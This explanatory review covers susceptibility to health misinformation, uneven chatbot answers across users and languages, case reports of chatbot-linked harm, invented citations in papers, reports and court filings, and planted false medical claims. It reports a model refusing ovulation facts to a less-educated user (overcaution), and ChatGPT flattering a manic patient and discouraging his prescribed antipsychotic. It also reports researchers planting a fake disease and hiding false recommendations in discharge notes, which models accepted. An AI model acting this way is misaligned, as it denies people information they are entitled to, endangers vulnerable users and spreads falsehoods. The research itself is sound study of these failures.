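Researchers usually measure analytical thinking with puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong. It had one of the strongest effects in the news experiments, raising d′ by 0.66. But people with high scores were also more inclined to believe headlines that suited their politics.

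People were much more likely to call a headline true if it seemed familiar, whether or not it was true. Familiarity shifted response bias by 1.03, more than any other factor, but had no clear effect on discrimination, the ability to tell true headlines from false ones. Only six of the 31 experiments measured familiarity, and they relied on people's own reports, so someone might have said a headline looked familiar because it sounded right. Still, Sultan and colleagues point to many experiments in which repeating a claim made people believe it more.

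### How much is readiness to believe?

Scherer and colleagues found that people who believed false posts on one subject also tended to believe false posts on the others, with correlations of about 0.70. They concluded that some people are generally susceptible to health misinformation. But these people may have trouble telling true posts from false ones, may readily believe posts whether or not they are true, or both.

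People's ratings of false posts were almost unrelated to their ratings of true ones, with correlations between −0.10 and 0.04. The correlation would be positive if people differed only in their readiness to believe posts, and negative if they differed only in their ability to tell true posts from false ones. A correlation near zero is what we would expect if both differences mattered about equally, although it could also mean that true and false posts appeal to separate attitudes. The researchers adjusted their main results for each person's ratings of true posts, which removes some of the effect of readiness to believe.

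The autism survey also included true causes, such as genetics and premature birth. Belief in the unsupported causes correlated only weakly (0.24) with belief in the biological ones. People who trusted scientists a lot scored lower on belief in the unsupported causes and higher on belief in the biological ones. A general habit of answering "true" can't produce that pattern, so Perlis and colleagues are right that people who believe the vaccine claim aren't simply accepting any proposed cause.

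### The conflicts over age and education

Little evidence supports the common belief that older people are the most gullible online. In the pooled news experiments, they were better than younger people at telling true headlines from false ones, and more inclined to call headlines false. In the autism survey, the odds of blaming vaccines were 0.64 times as high for people aged 65 and over as for 18- to 24-year-olds, and the odds of blaming acetaminophen were 0.43 times as high.

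Belief doesn't decline steadily with age, though. The odds of blaming vaccines were 1.64 times as high among people aged 35 to 44 as among the youngest adults. People in the older group are more likely to be raising young children and may have come across the claim more often, but the survey can't test this explanation. In the Covid surveys, older people were less susceptible in four countries and more susceptible in Mexico.

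Older people who join online studies are probably more comfortable using the internet than others their age, so these results may overstate how well older people perform in general. In the news experiments, people recruited through Amazon's MTurk had a d′ 0.60 higher than those recruited through another service, Lucid. Since the choice of recruitment service can make that much difference, small differences between age groups in a single study are weak evidence of an age effect.

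Older adults also share more false news than younger adults, even though they are better at recognizing it. *Susceptibility to digital health misinformation* divides susceptibility into three parts: judging a claim credible, letting it influence a decision, and sharing it. A group can do well on one of these and badly on another.

The evidence on education conflicts more directly. Scherer and colleagues found that more educated people believed fewer false health posts, with effects of 0.10 to 0.14 standard deviations. In the news experiments, education had no clear effect on how well people told true headlines from false ones, and it made them slightly more inclined to believe both. In the Covid surveys, more educated people were very slightly more susceptible overall, but the effect was not clear in any single country. In the autism survey, the unadjusted share who blamed vaccines was 30%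 among high school graduates, 25% among college graduates and 28% among people with a graduate degree.

Nan and colleagues say in their review that age and education both protect people against believing false health information, but *Engagement With and Use of Health Information on Social Media*, a later paper, describes the review's findings on age, education, sex and income as mixed.

The type of claim might explain some of this. One of the false posts about statins claimed that red yeast rice lowers cholesterol as well as a statin does. It does lower cholesterol, but less than the recommended statins, so a reader needs some medical knowledge to spot the error. Almost everyone has heard the claim about vaccines and autism, and people may accept or reject it according to whom they trust. Education could therefore help people judge the first kind of claim but make little difference to the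 second. None of these studies tested this explanation by giving the same people both kinds.

### The person and the circumstances

Scherer and colleagues tested explanations that focus mainly on the individual, such as a lack of knowledge or a failure to think carefully. But people also differ in how much false information they see, whether they have a doctor to ask, and how the health system has treated them.

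People who see more false claims form more false beliefs, even if their judgment is the same as everyone else's. If two people each believe 30% of the false claims they see, and one sees 50 a month while the other sees 10, the first forms 15 false beliefs a month and the second forms 3. Most experiments show everyone the same claims, half of them false, so they can't measure this difference.

How much misinformation people report seeing is a poor measure of how likely they are to believe it. In the survey described in *Perceptions of health misinformation on social media*, 36% of US adults said they saw a lot of health misinformation on social media. The odds of saying so were a little over half as high for Black and Hispanic adults as for white adults, and 1.45 times as high for college graduates as for other people. Those who report little misinformation may see less of it or recognise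 less of what they see.

Frequent social media use also doesn't reliably predict who believes false health claims. Nan and colleagues link it to more belief in such claims, but in the autism survey, the odds of blaming vaccines were 0.72 times as high among people who used social media several times a day as among those who used it less than weekly. Perlis and colleagues suggest that people who rarely use social media may also have less access to reliable information.

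Contact with a doctor may help people recognize false health information. People taking a statin rated false posts about statins 0.22 standard deviations less accurate than others did, one of the largest effects in the study. A doctor may have explained the drug to them, but they may also have dismissed claims that conflicted with their decision to take it. Having health insurance made no difference, though 94% of the sample had it, so there were few uninsured people to compare.

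Distrust can be both a personal attitude and a reasonable response to bad treatment. In the autism survey, the odds of blaming vaccines were about a third as high among people who trusted scientists a lot as among those who didn't trust them at all. For trust in hospitals and doctors, the odds were about half as high. *Trust in institutions and misinformation susceptibility both independently explain vaccine skepticism*, a Dutch study, found small to modest relationships between trust in institutions and the ability to tell true claims from false ones. None of these studies can show whether distrust leads to false beliefs or the reverse.

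Racial differences are difficult to interpret. Black adults' odds of blaming vaccines for autism were 1.25 times those of white adults, after adjustment for education, income and other background factors. Scherer and colleagues found no clear difference between white and other participants after also adjusting for trust and health literacy. One possible explanation is that discrimination by medical institutions leads to distrust, which makes false claims more believable. If so, adjusting for trust hides part of the harm that discrimination did. However, Scherer and colleagues had a much smaller sample and combined all non-white participants into one group, so the two results may differ by chance.

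Trusting a source protects people from false health information only when the source is right. In the autism survey, trust in Donald Trump was associated with 4.5 times the odds of blaming vaccines for autism.

Language barriers can keep people from getting good information at all. In *Designing Beyond Language* (2025), patient navigators, who help people find their way through the health system, describe clients with limited English. Most of the Spanish interpreters they met came from Mexico and were less familiar with other dialects. Some clients also had little experience with computers, and some read poorly in both English and Spanish, so even a chatbot that writes perfect Spanish would be of limited use to those who have trouble reading it.

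### Whether everyone gets the same answers

A chatbot can also give people different information depending on how they write or what they say about themselves. A group that gets less accurate answers could hold more false beliefs even if its members judge answers as well as anyone else.

Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, put a short biography of an invented user before each of 1,817 multiple-choice questions. In one comparison, Claude Opus gave these shares of correct answers to school-level science questions:

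| User | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No biography | 95.6% |
| Highly educated, from Iran | 94.8% |
| Less educated, from the United States | 91.7% |
| Less educated, from Iran | 69.3% |

GPT-4's accuracy hardly changed, from 96.2% with no user biography to 95.4% for the less educated Iranian user. Refusals counted as incorrect, so part of Claude's drop in accuracy came from withholding information rather than giving false answers. In one case, Claude declined to tell a user with little schooling which day of the menstrual cycle ovulation usually occurs on, although it answered correctly for other users.

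Some of the effect may come from adding any biography, regardless of what it says. Llama 3's score fell from 88.7% to 67.4% when the biography described a highly educated American, lower than the 74.3% it scored for a less educated one. The researchers acknowledge that their biographies were exaggerated, and few people introduce themselves this way before asking a question. All three models are more than two years old.

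The more recent *MIRA* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested ordinary differences in wording. The researchers wrote each of 60 low-risk health questions in English and Chinese, formally and informally, and with signs of high or low health literacy. The low-literacy versions used less medical vocabulary and were less organised. With some further variations, this produced 4,320 prompts, which the researchers gave to five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

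The models answered every question, but they consistently gave less complete answers, with fewer concrete next steps, to the low-literacy versions. Two medically trained reviewers checked 230 answers and found no factual errors, though the true error rate on such questions could still be as high as about 1.3%. Results in Chinese were not uniformly worse than in English.

The missing information matters because both the audits and the doctors' gradings found that AI health answers often leave things out. But a shorter answer isn't always worse. The checklists behind the scores could include biological mechanisms, and someone who asks in plain words why they keep getting hives may not want an explanation of histamine release. When the researchers told the models to change only the style and keep the medical content the same, the loss of information shrank for most of them, by about 8% for Claude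 and 6% for Qwen.

Language makes a larger difference, though a much smaller one in the best commercial models. In *HealMed* (2026), 14 models answered medical questions in nine languages, and two bilingual medical experts reviewed every translation. Averaged over all models, accuracy was 2 to 4 percentage points lower in German, Spanish and Portuguese than in English. It was 15 points lower in Swahili and 29 points lower in Zulu.

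The five commercial models, which included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8, averaged only 1.9 to 5.5 points lower accuracy in Thai, Swahili and Zulu than in the six better-resourced languages. The gap was 26.8 points for Qwen2.5-72B, an open model, and 14 to 21 points for three models built for medicine. The risk to a Zulu speaker therefore depends heavily on which model a product uses. Most of the questions were exam-style, but a smaller set of open questions showed the same pattern. In Zulu, 64% of the answers had problems with medical terms.

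*Prompting language influences diagnostic reasoning and accuracy of large language models* (2026) also found a gap in the models' diagnoses between English and another language. OpenAI's o3 was the only model with no gap in the overall score.

In diagnosis, the model also has to work from what the patient says. In *MedRoundsQA* (2026), simulated patients with the same illness described it in different ways. The models' accuracy rose almost steadily with the patient's education and dropped substantially when the patient used broken language. The patient's emotional state had much less effect. Less educated patients gave less precise and less organised accounts, which would also make a doctor's job harder, so the models did not necessarily treat them unfairly. Participants in the experiment by Bean and colleagues often left out important symptoms, and the *MedRoundsQA* results suggest that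 this loss of information may be worse for people with less education.

All of these tests used invented users. They show that someone can get a worse answer by expressing the same need differently, but not how often this happens to real people.

### Health literacy and checking a chatbot's sources

A poor answer does less damage if the reader checks it. Degachi, Niforatos and Kortuem (2026) tested whether people with low health literacy check less in *The effect of agent persona on source-clicking, reliance and trust*. In July 2025, 57 people from the EU and UK read a scripted chatbot conversation about coffee and heart health. One of the chatbot's three answers contained an error, and each answer came with two links to pages with correct information. About half of the participants saw a friendly version with emojis and jokes, and the others saw a scientific version with more statistics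 and technical terms. Everyone then answered three true-or-false questions.

Two thirds of the participants (38 of 57) clicked no links. One said that the chatbot "also pasted source links, however, I did not double check it."

People with low health literacy clicked fewer links than people with high health literacy in the friendly version, but more in the scientific version. The researchers suggest that this group may have struggled with the technical language and opened the sources to understand it. If so, making an answer easier to read could also make people less likely to check it.

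This result is very uncertain. Only 17 participants had low health literacy, and they were split between the two versions. The statistical model estimated 18 coefficients from 57 people. It also assumed that the variance in source visits would be about equal to the average. The average was 3.6 and the variance about 58, mainly because four people opened source pages more than 20 times each. This mismatch makes the reported p-values far too small. One coefficient was −71 on a logarithmic scale, which would mean practically no visits. The model was probably fitting the behaviour of a few unusual people.

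Health literacy had no clear effect on how often people agreed with the chatbot or answered the questions correctly. The experiment had so few people, and only three questions for each, that it could easily have missed a real effect. It therefore gives no good evidence either way on whether people with low health literacy rely more on wrong AI answers.

### From false posts to false AI answers

Of the studies above, only the experiment by Degachi and colleagues measured how a personal trait relates to reliance on a chatbot. The idea that people who believe false posts are also more likely to believe false AI answers is mostly an assumption.

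Susceptibility to false health information may carry over from one source to another, at least in some respects. Someone who knows what statins do can spot a false claim about them in a Facebook post or a chatbot's answer. The strong correlations among beliefs about statins, cancer and vaccines suggest that susceptibility also carries over from one subject to another.

False posts and wrong AI answers often differ in content. The false posts that Scherer and colleagues found tended to reject standard medicine, so people who distrusted the health system were more likely to believe them. A chatbot may instead give a conventional answer that leaves out a warning. Someone who distrusts conventional medicine might dismiss that answer, while someone who trusts doctors might accept it, even though the same trust could protect them from false posts.

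Degachi and colleagues cite earlier work in which people with higher health literacy trusted a chatbot's answers more. In Li and Aral's experiment, people with degrees also trusted AI answers more to begin with, though references raised trust more among people without degrees.

Readiness to believe also has different consequences when most answers are right. If groups A and B each read 100 AI answers, of which 90 are right and 10 are wrong, they will believe:

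| | Right answers believed | Wrong answers believed |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 72 | 4 |
| Group B | 54 | 2 |

Group A believes two more wrong answers than group B, but also eighteen more right ones. It may be better off overall, unless the wrong answers are dangerous enough to outweigh the benefit of the right ones. If group A also gets worse answers because of its language or wording, the risks multiply. With 20 wrong answers instead of 10, it would believe eight of them, four times as many as group B.

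The amount of harm also depends on who asks chatbots about health and who calls a doctor before acting on the answer.

An experiment could test the assumption directly by showing the same people a set of true and false posts and a set of right and wrong AI answers, then comparing each person's d′ and response bias for the posts with those for the AI answers. It would need far more than 57 participants, including enough people with low health literacy and limited English.

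Those groups may also have the most to gain from chatbots. Degachi and colleagues describe a 2016 study by Bickmore and colleagues in which people with low health literacy used a conversational search tool to find clinical trials, which they had been unable to do with ordinary search.

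## Case reports of harm and the spread of invented references

Case reports can show how a chatbot's answer led to harm, from the question a patient asked to the effect on their body, but not how often such harm happens. If the chat wasn't saved, the report depends on the patient's memory of what the chatbot wrote.

### Bromide in place of table salt

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man with no psychiatric history who came to an emergency department because he believed his neighbour was poisoning him. He was very thirsty but suspicious of the water that staff offered him. Within a day he was hallucinating and had tried to escape, so the hospital held him involuntarily and gave him an antipsychotic drug.

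His blood tests appeared to show too much chloride because the usual test registers large amounts of bromide as chloride. A direct measurement found 1,700 milligrams of bromide per litre of blood, more than 230 times the upper limit of the normal range (0.9 to 7.3). Bromide poisoning, or bromism, was common in the early 20th century, when many over-the-counter medicines contained bromide, but few doctors now see it.

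As the man recovered, he explained that he had read about the harms of table salt, which is sodium chloride. He noticed that all the advice was about reducing sodium, so he decided to cut out chloride as an experiment. He consulted ChatGPT and read that bromide can replace chloride. For three months, he replaced salt with sodium bromide bought online. He spent three weeks in hospital, and two weeks after leaving he was still well without medication.

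The evidence that bromide made him ill is very strong, given the level in his blood and his recovery once he stopped taking it. The evidence about ChatGPT's part is weaker, because the doctors never saw the conversation and could only work out from the dates that he had probably used ChatGPT 3.5 or 4.0. When they asked version 3.5 what can replace chloride, its answer included bromide and a note that context matters, but no specific health warning or question about why they wanted to know.

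The doctors think the answer the man read was probably about some other use, such as cleaning. If so, it may have been true, and dangerous only because he applied it to food, so a fact-checker could have passed it. We also don't know what he would have done without ChatGPT, since cutting out chloride was his own idea and sodium bromide was easy to buy.

When Live Science asked OpenAI about the case for its article *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT*, a spokesperson pointed to the company's terms, which state that its services are not intended to diagnose or treat any health condition.

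### Advice against a prescribed drug

In another case, the doctors did have a transcript. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his 30s who had taken psilocybin mushrooms, ketamine, cocaine and alcohol at a recreational event. He slept about five hours in total over six nights. He came to believe that his brain had been rewired and perfected, and he had long, emotional conversations with ChatGPT-4o.

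When a manic man asked ChatGPT what mania is, it replied that mania usually involves a loss of insight, and then praised him for "checking in". The statement was correct, but ChatGPT used it to reassure him. He also asked whether its answers were right, and it told him that they were "rooted in real psychological science". It discouraged him from taking olanzapine, an antipsychotic that the emergency doctors had prescribed, and he refused the drug, citing the chatbot's advice.

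The doctors detained him under mental health law because his behaviour put him and others at risk. He accepted olanzapine on the ward, and his care plan barred him from using ChatGPT.

Shah and Morrin think the drugs were the more likely cause of his illness and say they can't determine how much the chatbot contributed, if at all. ChatGPT also gave him some sensible advice, such as getting enough sleep and not leaving his job without a plan. He later refused olanzapine again in another hospital, while his chatbot use was restricted, and recovered without it. He might therefore have refused it the first time regardless of what ChatGPT wrote.

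The cause of the illness is clear in the bromide case, but the conversation is lost, whereas most of the conversation survives in the mania case and the cause is uncertain.

Shah and Morrin also cite an OpenAI estimate that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or 560,000 people, show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. But the estimate includes all users with apparent symptoms, many of whom would have been ill without ChatGPT.

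### Invented references in published papers

Neither patient is known to have relied on an invented reference. The best evidence on what happens to such references after a chatbot produces them comes from academic papers, where researchers can check whether each cited work exists.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. The papers came from three sites that post research before peer review (arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN) and from PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles. They narrowed down the suspicious references in four steps:

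1. They searched for each title in an index built from two large databases of academic work, which matched 95.1% of the references.
2. They used GPT-4o-mini to remove references to things that aren't academic works, which left 2.33% unmatched.
3. They extracted the remaining titles again, more carefully, and repeated the search. This left 1.54%.
4. They looked up the rest in Google Scholar.

Some real references still fail such a search, because the title is garbled or the journal is obscure. To account for these, the researchers measured the share of unmatched references before ChatGPT came out and counted only the increase since then as invented. For example, if the share was 1.0% in 2022 and 1.3% in 2025, they would estimate that 0.3% of references in 2025 were invented.

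By August 2025, their estimates were as follows:

| Collection | Share of references invented | Number that month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 |

The unmatched share was fairly stable until late 2022, then rose, most steeply from mid-2024, with no sign of levelling off. The researchers estimate that the four collections gained 146,932 invented references in all of 2025. This figure is less exact than it looks, because it assumes that the trends up to August continued, and the PubMed Central part is based on a 10% sample.

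The evidence linking invented references to AI is indirect, because nobody observed how the papers were written. But invented references were more common in fields where more of the writing showed signs of AI use (a correlation of 0.44), and in individual papers with those signs.

Most of the affected papers contain only a few invented references, so readers can't avoid the problem by rejecting obviously shoddy papers. On arXiv, the share of papers with a small proportion of unmatched references (up to a tenth) rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with half or more rose by only 0.1. The real researchers named in invented references tended to be prominent, with 69% more publications than those credited on comparable real references, and their names could make the invented references more convincing.

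Peer review removed few of the suspect references. Zhao and colleagues followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references through to publication and found that 85.3% of those references were still there. This figure may overstate how many invented references get through, because some unmatched references are real papers that reviewers would have no reason to remove. But Fortune (2026) also reports that papers with invented references passed peer review at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and appeared in the final proceedings.

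### Two very different counts

Maxim Topaz, who led the test of 26 models' references, also led an audit of PubMed Central, published in *The Lancet* in May 2026. According to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026), the share of papers citing a non-existent work rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. The twelvefold rise reported between 2023 and 2025 is probably in fabricated references rather than affected papers, because the share of affected papers rose about sixfold.

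Both audits found that fake references are becoming more common, but they disagree on how common they are. The Lancet audit found 4,046 fake references among 97.1 million (CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers*), or one in 24,000, while Zhao and colleagues estimate one in 370 for PubMed Central in August 2025. Part of the gap arises because the Lancet figure averages over three years, including the early ones when fakes were rare. The audits also differ on the share of papers affected. The Lancet audit's figure of one in 458 papers is about 0.2%, whereas Zhao and colleagues found that the share of papers with at least one invented reference had risen by at least 2 percentage points in every collection.

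How the Lancet audit selected references may explain much of this. HealthDay (2026) reports that the audit checked only references with a PubMed identifier and excluded the other 23%. PubMed gives identifiers to papers it lists, so an invented paper has one only if somebody attached another paper's number. Most of the invented references were therefore probably among those excluded.

Zhao and colleagues' estimate could instead be too high, because they count a real paper as missing if its title is distorted enough, and anything else that has made references harder to match since 2022 would also raise the figure. Still, their figure is probably closer to the truth, because they didn't exclude the references most likely to be fake.

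Even on the higher estimate, fewer than 3 in 1,000 references in PubMed Central were invented. An invented reference doesn't make the sentence that cites it false, and neither audit checked whether those sentences were true. A doctor who reads a journal article is still very unlikely to get bad medical information because of a fake reference.

### A consulting report with 45 endnotes

A reference can also mislead without being wholly invented. In October 2025, the consulting firm KPMG published a report on how organisations around the world use AI agents. GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations*, published in June 2026, found that only five of the KPMG report's 45 endnotes pointed accurately to real sources. Another 28 gave a wrong title, author or date for a source that GPTZero could more or less identify, and 12 were too vague to match to a source. GPTZero sells the tool that flagged the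 endnotes and acknowledges that the tool sometimes flags real references, but its staff also checked the endnotes by hand.

They then compared the 33 identifiable sources with the claims in the report:

| Endnote | Supports the claim | Partly supports it | Does not support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate (5) | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Altered (28) | 11 | 5 | 12 |

The altered endnotes supported their claims at least as often as the accurate ones, though five is too few for a firm comparison. For instance, the endnote for a claim about how the Swiss bank UBS uses AI agents led to a real article with the right title, but the article doesn't describe AI agents. Another, for a claim about AI agents at a Japanese railway company, led to a 2019 press release that doesn't mention AI.

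UBS, the UK's National Health Service, Swiss Federal Railways and Transport for London all said KPMG's AI report misdescribed their use of AI, and KPMG withdrew it (The Next Web's *KPMG pulled its AI report*). GPTZero thinks an AI research tool produced the errors, because a person would be unlikely to paraphrase nearly every title. But nobody has confirmed which system KPMG used or how much of the report the system wrote (AI Incident Database's *KPMG Report Allegedly Included Hallucinated Citations and Inaccurate Agentic AI Case Studies*, 2026).

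Other firms have had problems similar to KPMG's. AB magazine reports that EY Canada recalled a report in May 2026 after an investigation found that up to 60% of its references were hallucinated, and that Deloitte had submitted corrected versions of two reports.

Before KPMG withdrew its report, trade publications and a major Czech newspaper had covered it, and ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 had cited it. Edward Tian, GPTZero's chief executive, calls errors that spread this way "secondary hallucinations" (The Decoder's *KPMG fabricated AI case studies in a report*). One figure the press repeated was that 55% of chief executives rank AI as their top investment priority. GPTZero couldn't reconcile this with KPMG's own survey of chief executives, but says there may be an innocent explanation. So the press and chatbots reused an unreliable report, but it's less clear how many of its false statements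 they repeated.

### From an invented reference to a search result

An invented reference could find its way back to chatbots as an apparently real source. This would take four steps, and the evidence is weakest for the last.

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| A model invents a reference | Observed in many tests |
| Someone publishes it | Observed as a rise across millions of papers, but rarely traced to a particular chat |
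| A search service lists it | Observed in Google Scholar |
| Another model finds it and cites it as real | Observed with a planted disease, and in part with the KPMG report |

Invented references often originate when someone who needs references asks a model for them. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* reports an audit of ten models in which none of 3,030 answers contained a formal citation unless the prompt had asked for one.

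Once a paper with an invented reference is online, Google Scholar may give the cited work its own entry, even though the work doesn't exist. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of entries that they couldn't link to any real publication but that already appeared in other papers' reference lists. An author who looks up a suspicious title and finds it in Google Scholar may conclude that the paper exists.

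Zhao and colleagues' method has the same weakness. They accepted a reference as valid if Google Scholar showed that several papers had consistently cited the same title. Their count would therefore miss an invented reference that had spread widely enough.

For the last step, they point out that developers train models on the same open-access papers, so future models could learn today's invented references. They did not test this. A chatbot with web search could also find an invented reference without new training, though it would usually find only the title.

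### A disease that does not exist

Researchers can trace a falsehood more easily when they planted it themselves, because they know where it started. In early 2024, Almira Osmanovic Thunström and colleagues made up a disease called bixonimania. According to Smithsonian magazine, they published two blog posts about it and two papers on a preprint server. The lead author's name translates as "lying loser", and one title contained the phrase "A Real B.S. Design". Chatbots still described bixonimania as a real disease.

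Osmanovic Thunström was surprised that the preprints had so much influence, since almost anyone can post one. The preprint server has since removed both papers.

The experiment shows that a few web pages can be enough to get a made-up disease into chatbots' answers. But the test was easy to fail because nobody else had written about bixonimania, so a model that looked for information about it would have found only the planted pages. A false claim about a real disease would appear among thousands of accurate pages. Preprints about a new drug or a very rare condition might be almost the only pages on the subject, as the bixonimania pages were, and patients who look up those topics may have few other sources of information.

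### False claims written like medical records

Whether a planted claim spreads further depends partly on whether models reject it. Mahmud Omar and colleagues tested this with health myths from Reddit, short medical scenarios written by doctors, and real hospital discharge notes to which they added one false recommendation each. One note told patients with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus to drink cold milk, and several models accepted it (Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?*).

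In *Medical False Statements*, Dennstädt describes a study of 20 models and more than 3.4 million prompts. With neutral wording, the models accepted 46.1% of the false claims in discharge notes but only 8.9% of those from Reddit.

The researchers conclude that how a claim is written affects models' responses more than whether it is correct. The comparison is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because the claims also differed in content. The Reddit myths were already in circulation, so the models' training data probably included rebuttals of them, whereas the researchers made up the false recommendations and hid each one in an otherwise genuine note.

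Better evidence comes from testing the same claim with and without an added sentence. The models accepted a claim more often when the prompt said that an experienced senior clinician had confirmed it, but almost 20 percentage points less often when it said that many people supported the claim. In Li and Aral's experiment, by contrast, people trusted an answer more if a high percentage of users had supposedly found it helpful.

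GPT-4o accepted 10.6% of the false claims overall, while Gemma-3-4b, a small open model, accepted over 60%. According to a Lancet editorial reproduced in University of Nebraska Medical Center's *Large language models and misinformation*, models built for medicine did consistently worse than general ones, and the study didn't look at patients' health or their trust in the tools. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may accept fewer false claims. The study also didn't include false claims in research papers, so it doesn't show whether a preprint's academic style helped bixonimania spread.

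### Corrections and checks

Some false material gets removed. KPMG and EY Canada withdrew their reports, and arXiv's moderators reject some papers with invented references, although they don't specifically check reference lists. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of the invented references submitted to arXiv get through, so moderators stop about a fifth.

Topaz told ThePrint that 98.4% of the 2,810 papers his team flagged remain uncorrected, which means journals have acted on only about 45. Some editors may not have known about the problem until the audit appeared.

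Automatic checks before publication could catch more invented references, because a program can look up a title in seconds. Researchers could also ask several models for references and keep only those that more than one model gives. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, 16.5% of all citations were accurate, compared with 95.6% of those given by at least three models. This works because different models tend to produce different invented papers. But if they all retrieve the same planted preprint, they could all give the same fake reference.

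Checking whether a source supports a claim is much harder than checking whether the source exists. A program that only looked up titles would have passed the endnote about UBS.

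## Evidence from legal and financial advice

Courts publish their decisions, so the law has a public record of people who relied on a chatbot's invented sources. Medicine has only scattered case reports, and personal finance has even less.

### Mata v. Avianca

In 2023, two New York lawyers used ChatGPT for legal research in a personal injury claim against the airline Avianca. They filed a document citing at least six court decisions that did not exist, including *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, with invented quotations. When the airline's lawyers and the judge questioned the cases, the two lawyers stood by them and submitted purported copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written.

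Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000 and made them write to their client and to every judge whose name appeared on a fake decision. Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database of court decisions, records that Castel penalised them for more than the original mistake. He found that they had acted in bad faith because they avoided checking and misled the court once the problem was known.

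Six weeks before *Mata v. Avianca* made the problem famous, an appeal court in Western Australia dismissed the appeal of a self-represented man who had cited authorities that the court called fictitious. The judges suspected that he had used a program such as ChatGPT.

### How many cases there are

Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, started the database in April 2025. It held an estimated 712 decisions at the end of that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), and 2,334 by late November 2026, according to Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026).

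Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, produced the most detailed breakdown from a copy of the database it downloaded on October 12, 2026. Vaquill has a commercial interest in the subject, but anyone can repeat its counts from the same file.

| Entries on October 12, 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| All countries | 2,184 |
| United States | 1,492 |
| US, people representing themselves | 885 |
| US, lawyers | 587 |
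| US lawyers, with a professional sanction | 116 |
| US lawyers, with a payment of more than $1 | 158 |

About 59% of the US entries involve people without a lawyer, and 39% involve lawyers. The rest mostly involve experts, judges and prosecutors. US entries involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

The United States accounts for 68% of the database, but this doesn't show that Americans make more of these mistakes. Charlotin told Robert that US coverage is particularly strong because court information there is easier to get.

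Counts for the United Kingdom depend heavily on how a case is defined. The barrister Matthew Lee's separate list reached 100 confirmed and suspected cases in October 2026 (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*). The Bureau of Investigative Journalism searched published judgments from England and Wales and found at least 25 affected cases in 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *Bureau Trawl Shared With Guardian Finds at Least 25 England and Wales* (2026). The Bureau's count also includes other problems with AI tools, such as AI-generated witness statements.

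In England, a senior Crown prosecutor cited an imaginary precedent to the High Court, and two judges called the explanation "unsatisfactory". The Guardian understood that the reference came from an AI response to an internet search, a kind of answer many people now see, according to an extract in *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026).

### Why the count is not an error rate

A fake citation enters the database only if somebody notices it, the court discusses it in more than a passing remark, and Charlotin finds the decision. It is left out if the parties settle first or the judge ignores it without comment. The database also includes some decisions in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed, so a few entries may not belong.

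Nobody knows how many court filings people write with AI, so the error rate can't be calculated. The number of entries could rise because AI tools make more mistakes, because more people use them, or because judges have learned to look for mistakes. Charlotin himself thinks there aren't that many cases, all things considered.

The number of decisions per quarter may now be falling. Robert gives 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth so far. Charlotin largely credits better models and tools.

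However, it is too early to be sure that the decline is real, because decisions can take months to reach the database. The four figures for 2026 add up to 1,390, so the other 944 of the 2,334 entries must date from earlier years. At the end of December 2025, the database held only about 712 entries, so more than 200 older decisions were added after their year ended. The third-quarter figure would need to grow by only 23% to match the first quarter's, although the first quarter's may grow too.

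### What courts do about it

Many entries record only a warning. In December 2025, for example, Charlotin lists a warning in Kansas and an admonishment in Nevada, both for people representing themselves. The same month, a court referred a Florida lawyer to the bar. At the other extreme, a federal court in Mississippi disqualified a party's lawyers, fined them and ordered an audit of all their past filings (Charlotin).

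Among US entries involving lawyers, about a fifth record a professional sanction and about a quarter record a payment. These payments include the other side's legal fees as well as fines. The median is $3,000, and the largest is $110,204.38, in the Oregon case *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*. The lawyers in that case had removed the fake citations from their filing but left the statements of law that the citations were supposed to support, which the court called a cover-up.

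Courts often reduce the penalty when a lawyer is honest after the errors are found. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit fined a lawyer $2,500 and wrote that it would probably have imposed a lesser penalty if she had been more forthcoming.

Lawyers who file fake citations don't always lose the case. *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a lawyer whose law clerk found invented quotations in a draft. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it. The judge found seven false or misrepresented quotations, fined the lawyer $1,000 and ordered a three-hour course on AI, but still granted part of the lawyer's request. People representing themselves can face harsher penalties. In a Maine case from June 2023, the court dismissed a self-represented person's complaint and ordered them to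 pay the other side's fees and costs.

### Real cases that do not say what the tool says

As with other references, a real case cited for a point it doesn't support is harder to catch than an invented one. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) reports that 933 (42%) of 2,203 court matters listed in Charlotin's database in October 2026 included a real authority cited this way.

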